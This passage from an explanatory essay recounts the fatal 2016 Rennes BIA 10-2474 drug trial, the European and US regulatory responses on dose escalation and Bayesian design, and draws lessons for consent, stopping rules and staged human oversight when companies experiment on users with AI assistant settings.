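Ten years later, investigators in Rennes began a trial much more carefully, but one volunteer still died. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The Portuguese company Bial hoped to treat nerve pain with it and hired a French firm, Biotrial, to run the trial.

The French medicines regulator appointed an expert committee to look for the cause. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) calls the starting dose of 0.25 mg careful, since it was about one four-hundredth of the highest dose that animal studies suggested was safe. Volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg, and other groups then took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg a day for ten days, both without serious harm.

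On 6 January 2016, six people started on 50 mg a day. One went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day, and at eight the next morning staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The volunteer in hospital became brain-dead. Four of the others developed neurological symptoms, and two still had them when they left the hospital in Rennes.

None of the escalation designs described earlier would have prevented this. The drug had caused no serious reaction in the 84 other people who took it, so 3+3, the continual reassessment method (CRM) and the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) would all have raised the dose. The warnings were in measurements that these designs don't use:

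- Animal studies had suggested that 10 to 40 mg would block the enzyme completely. In people, 5 mg was almost enough, so 50 mg was about ten times the dose needed.
- From 20 mg a day, the amount of drug in volunteers' blood rose faster than the dose. But when the investigators chose 50 mg, the latest blood results they had were from the 10 mg group.

ANSM's experts thought the investigators should have revised their plan once they saw how little of the drug was needed to inhibit the enzyme. They also criticised the increase from 20 to 50 mg, a factor of 2.5, because earlier steps had only doubled the dose and steps should get smaller near the top of the dose range. They think the drug probably built up in the brain and bound to something other than its target, but they couldn't establish the exact mechanism.

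The stopping rule was also very loose. The trial would halt if four of the eight people in a cohort had severe intolerance, though only six of the eight were taking the drug. *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), a report by two government inspectors, points out that the protocol set no such threshold for life-threatening events or hospital admissions, and didn't explain when to stop dosing within a cohort. The inspectors concluded that the protocol broke no rules but didn't protect the volunteers well enough.

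The inspectors found three major failings in the response to the first volunteer's illness. Biotrial's staff didn't ask the hospital how the volunteer was before giving the other volunteers another dose. They didn't tell the others what had happened or ask whether they still consented, although the consent form had promised to tell them any important new information. The companies didn't inform the authorities until 14 January, three days after they stopped dosing.

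The two inquiries differ on whether Biotrial at first thought the drug could be responsible. The experts inferred that it didn't, but the inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel, report that the company had acknowledged a possible link when the volunteer went to hospital. If the inspectors are right, the sixth dose is much harder to excuse. Biotrial said it was shocked by their conclusions and had earlier denied any wrongdoing, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016).

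### What European regulators changed

The European Medicines Agency issued its first guidance on first-in-human trials in 2007 and revised it after the Rennes trial. The revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) covers almost every weakness that the inquiries found.

| Protection | In the Rennes trial | In the 2017 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Delay within a repeated-dose cohort | Everyone started together | One person takes the drug first, with one on placebo if the trial uses it |
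| Results needed before the next level | Blood results from two levels below | Results from the cohort immediately below |
| Step size | Larger near the top | Smaller if exposure may rise faster than the dose |
| Highest level | 100 mg planned, about 20 times the dose needed | Usually no higher than the range in which the drug has its intended effect |
| Stopping rule | Severe intolerance in four of eight people | One serious reaction, or two severe ones in a cohort, that the drug may have caused |

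Companies can depart from some of these rules if they give a scientific reason. They should tell participants about severe or serious reactions before the next planned dose, and consider putting outside experts on the committee that decides whether to continue. The guideline rules out compromising safety for speed or convenience.

The starting dose for healthy volunteers should normally be too low to have the drug's intended effect, but cancer patients can start at a higher dose. The European Medicines Agency also considers it inappropriate to look for a maximum tolerated dose (MTD) in healthy volunteers.

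Most users of an AI assistant resemble healthy volunteers more than cancer patients. If going past a user's limit causes real distress and not just mild annoyance, the European position suggests that the experimenter shouldn't look for that limit at all.

### Why the design is fixed and simulated first

Before anyone takes part in a trial, regulators also want to know how its decisions will be made. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on this for Bayesian trials, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It mainly concerns trials that test whether a drug is safe and effective, so applying it to dose-finding is partly an inference.

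Ji explains what the FDA expects. A company might define success as a high enough probability that the drug's benefit $d$ exceeds a useful minimum $a$:

$$P(d > a \mid \text{data}) \ge c.$$

A company should choose $a$, $c$ and the prior before the trial, then work out, usually by simulation, how often the design would reach the wrong conclusion under a range of plausible conditions. It should give the FDA its assumptions and code so that reviewers can check the results.

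In the running example, after the first nine people, a 25% limit on the chance of overdosing rules out level 3, while a 35% limit allows it. The timing matters because an experimenter who chose the limit after seeing these results could justify either decision.

Simulation can also reveal problems that are hard to see in the rule itself. Suppose a new warmth level is no better than the old one. A company starts with no preference between them and declares the new one better once the probability that it is better reaches 97.5%. If the company checks only at the end, it will be wrong 2.5% of the time. That rises to about 7% if it checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first success. Online experimenters can easily make this mistake because they can watch results arrive by the minute.

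Some Bayesians think such error rates are the wrong standard. Ji cites the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that decision-makers need the probability that a treatment works given the results, not the rate of false alarms over many imaginary trials. The FDA is willing to accept other measures of performance if the company and the agency agree on them first. Whichever measures it uses, the company has to evaluate the design in advance.

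People can overrule the software even when a trial's design is fixed. In the rViscumin trial, a steering committee made the final decisions. Burnett and colleagues report that the design once called for 4,000 nanograms per kilogram, but the team gave another patient 3,200 to learn more about how the body handled the drug. European rules also make it easier to slow a trial than to speed it up. A protocol can allow extra time to review results, but investigators need formal approval to shorten a review.

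An AI company would also need a rule for changes to the product. If it updated the underlying language model halfway through an experiment, level 3 might no longer feel the same, and the earlier results could be misleading. The protocol should specify in advance whether such an update would restart the experiment.

### What protection users have now

Technology companies constantly run *A/B tests*, in which they randomly give users different versions of a product and compare the results. They usually don't ask for consent to each test, relying instead on the general terms people accept when they open an account. In the United States, the main federal rules on human research cover studies the government conducts or funds, so a company testing its own product usually needs no outside ethics review.

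The best-known case is a Facebook experiment from 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company hid some emotional posts from 689,003 users for a week to see whether their own posts changed. The effect was tiny. The users didn't know about the experiment, and the researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked on the study, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal later published a statement of concern about consent and users' inability to opt out.

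Some AI experiments protect people better than others. Kirk and colleagues recruited volunteers for their warmth trials and left out the most extreme settings, whereas OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on ordinary users.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) comes closer to clinical rules, but only for some systems. Article 60 covers real-world tests of *high-risk* systems before they go on the market. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. A company must:

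- submit a test plan to a national authority and get its approval, which in many countries it can assume after 30 days without a reply;
- get informed consent from participants, with an exception for some law enforcement tests, and let them leave at any time;
- have qualified people oversee the test, and make sure that they can reverse or ignore the system's decisions;
- report serious incidents, and suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the danger;
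- finish within six months, or twelve with an extension.

These protections are reasonable, but they wouldn't cover most experiments on an assistant's warmth. An ordinary conversational assistant isn't on the high-risk list, although one that judged people's emotions from their voices might be. Article 60 also doesn't cover A/B tests on a product already on sale. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but a company can obey that ban without asking anyone to review its experiment.

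The Act's testing rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, so a company planning a test should check which parts now apply.

### Should product experiments meet clinical standards?

The case for stricter standards rests mainly on consent. The men in the TGN1412 trial knew they were taking an experimental drug, though they didn't know enough about the design. Someone who opens an app to talk about a bad day may have no idea that the company is testing how much warmth people can tolerate. Clinical investigators also screen volunteers, whereas an A/B test can include teenagers or people in crisis without anybody noticing. The company may also profit from the setting that makes people most attached.

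The main objection is that most product experiments, such as comparing two shades of blue, are too trivial to need an ethics committee. Strict rules could also leave users less safe if they applied only to experiments, because a company could avoid them by giving an untested version to everyone. Public opinion may encourage this. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often disapprove of randomly testing two policies although they would accept either one for everybody.

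Asking for consent can also bias the results. People who know that a study is about warmth may rate the assistant differently, and those who agree to take part may be unusually fond of AI. The company could reduce the first bias by telling participants the range of settings but not which one they have, much like the Royal Statistical Society's "open protocol, hidden allocation".

Both disasters also show that a trial can get formal approval despite an obvious danger. Reviewers of the TGN1412 trial asked sensible questions but overlooked the ten-minute gaps between participants' doses. The Rennes protocol complied with the rules. A technology company could have an ethics board and a long consent form and still have nobody able to stop a bad experiment in time.

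Protections should match the likely harm. The Royal Statistical Society recommends that both the company and the regulator classify each proposed dose as low, medium or high risk before a trial, and that healthy volunteers never receive the high-risk ones. An AI company could classify intensity levels in the same way. It could test a small change in tone under its ordinary terms. Testing a much warmer assistant would require specific consent, a stopping rule and an independent reviewer who could halt the test. Experiments that might seriously distress people in crisis would be off limits, at least without clinical supervision.

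### Staged exposure

Some of these protections take very little effort. Suppose a company wants to try a new level on 1,000 people, and 30% of them would have a serious reaction. Giving it to everyone at once would harm about 300. If the company instead started with ten people, waited, and went on to the rest only if none of the ten had a serious reaction, it would harm about 11 on average. If only 1% of people would react badly, the same precaution would lower the average number harmed only from 10 to 9, so the company would need larger stages and more monitoring.

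A company could also loosen human supervision in stages. Suppose a medical AI system can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only for a short list of topical treatments. A physician checks its work less closely as more patients use it.

| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
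| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Here the AI's independence increases while the treatments stay the same. The limited list works like a low starting dose. The first 100 patients have the strongest protection because a physician can catch a bad prescription before it reaches them. For later patients, a physician can only find the mistake afterward.

Checking a few hundred prescriptions supports only fairly weak conclusions about safety. If the physician found no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100, that would rule out a rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. Finding none among the first 500 would rule out a rate above 0.6%. A mistake that affected one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of not appearing among those 500. This may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same standard would be much too weak for a drug that could kill someone.

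The number of patients also doesn't show how long they have been observed. If 100 people signed up in a week, the physician could have approved all their prescriptions before a slow skin reaction appeared. A company that used these stages to test an assistant's warmth should therefore require a minimum observation period as well as a minimum number of users, and decide beforehand how many bad outcomes would return it to the previous stage.
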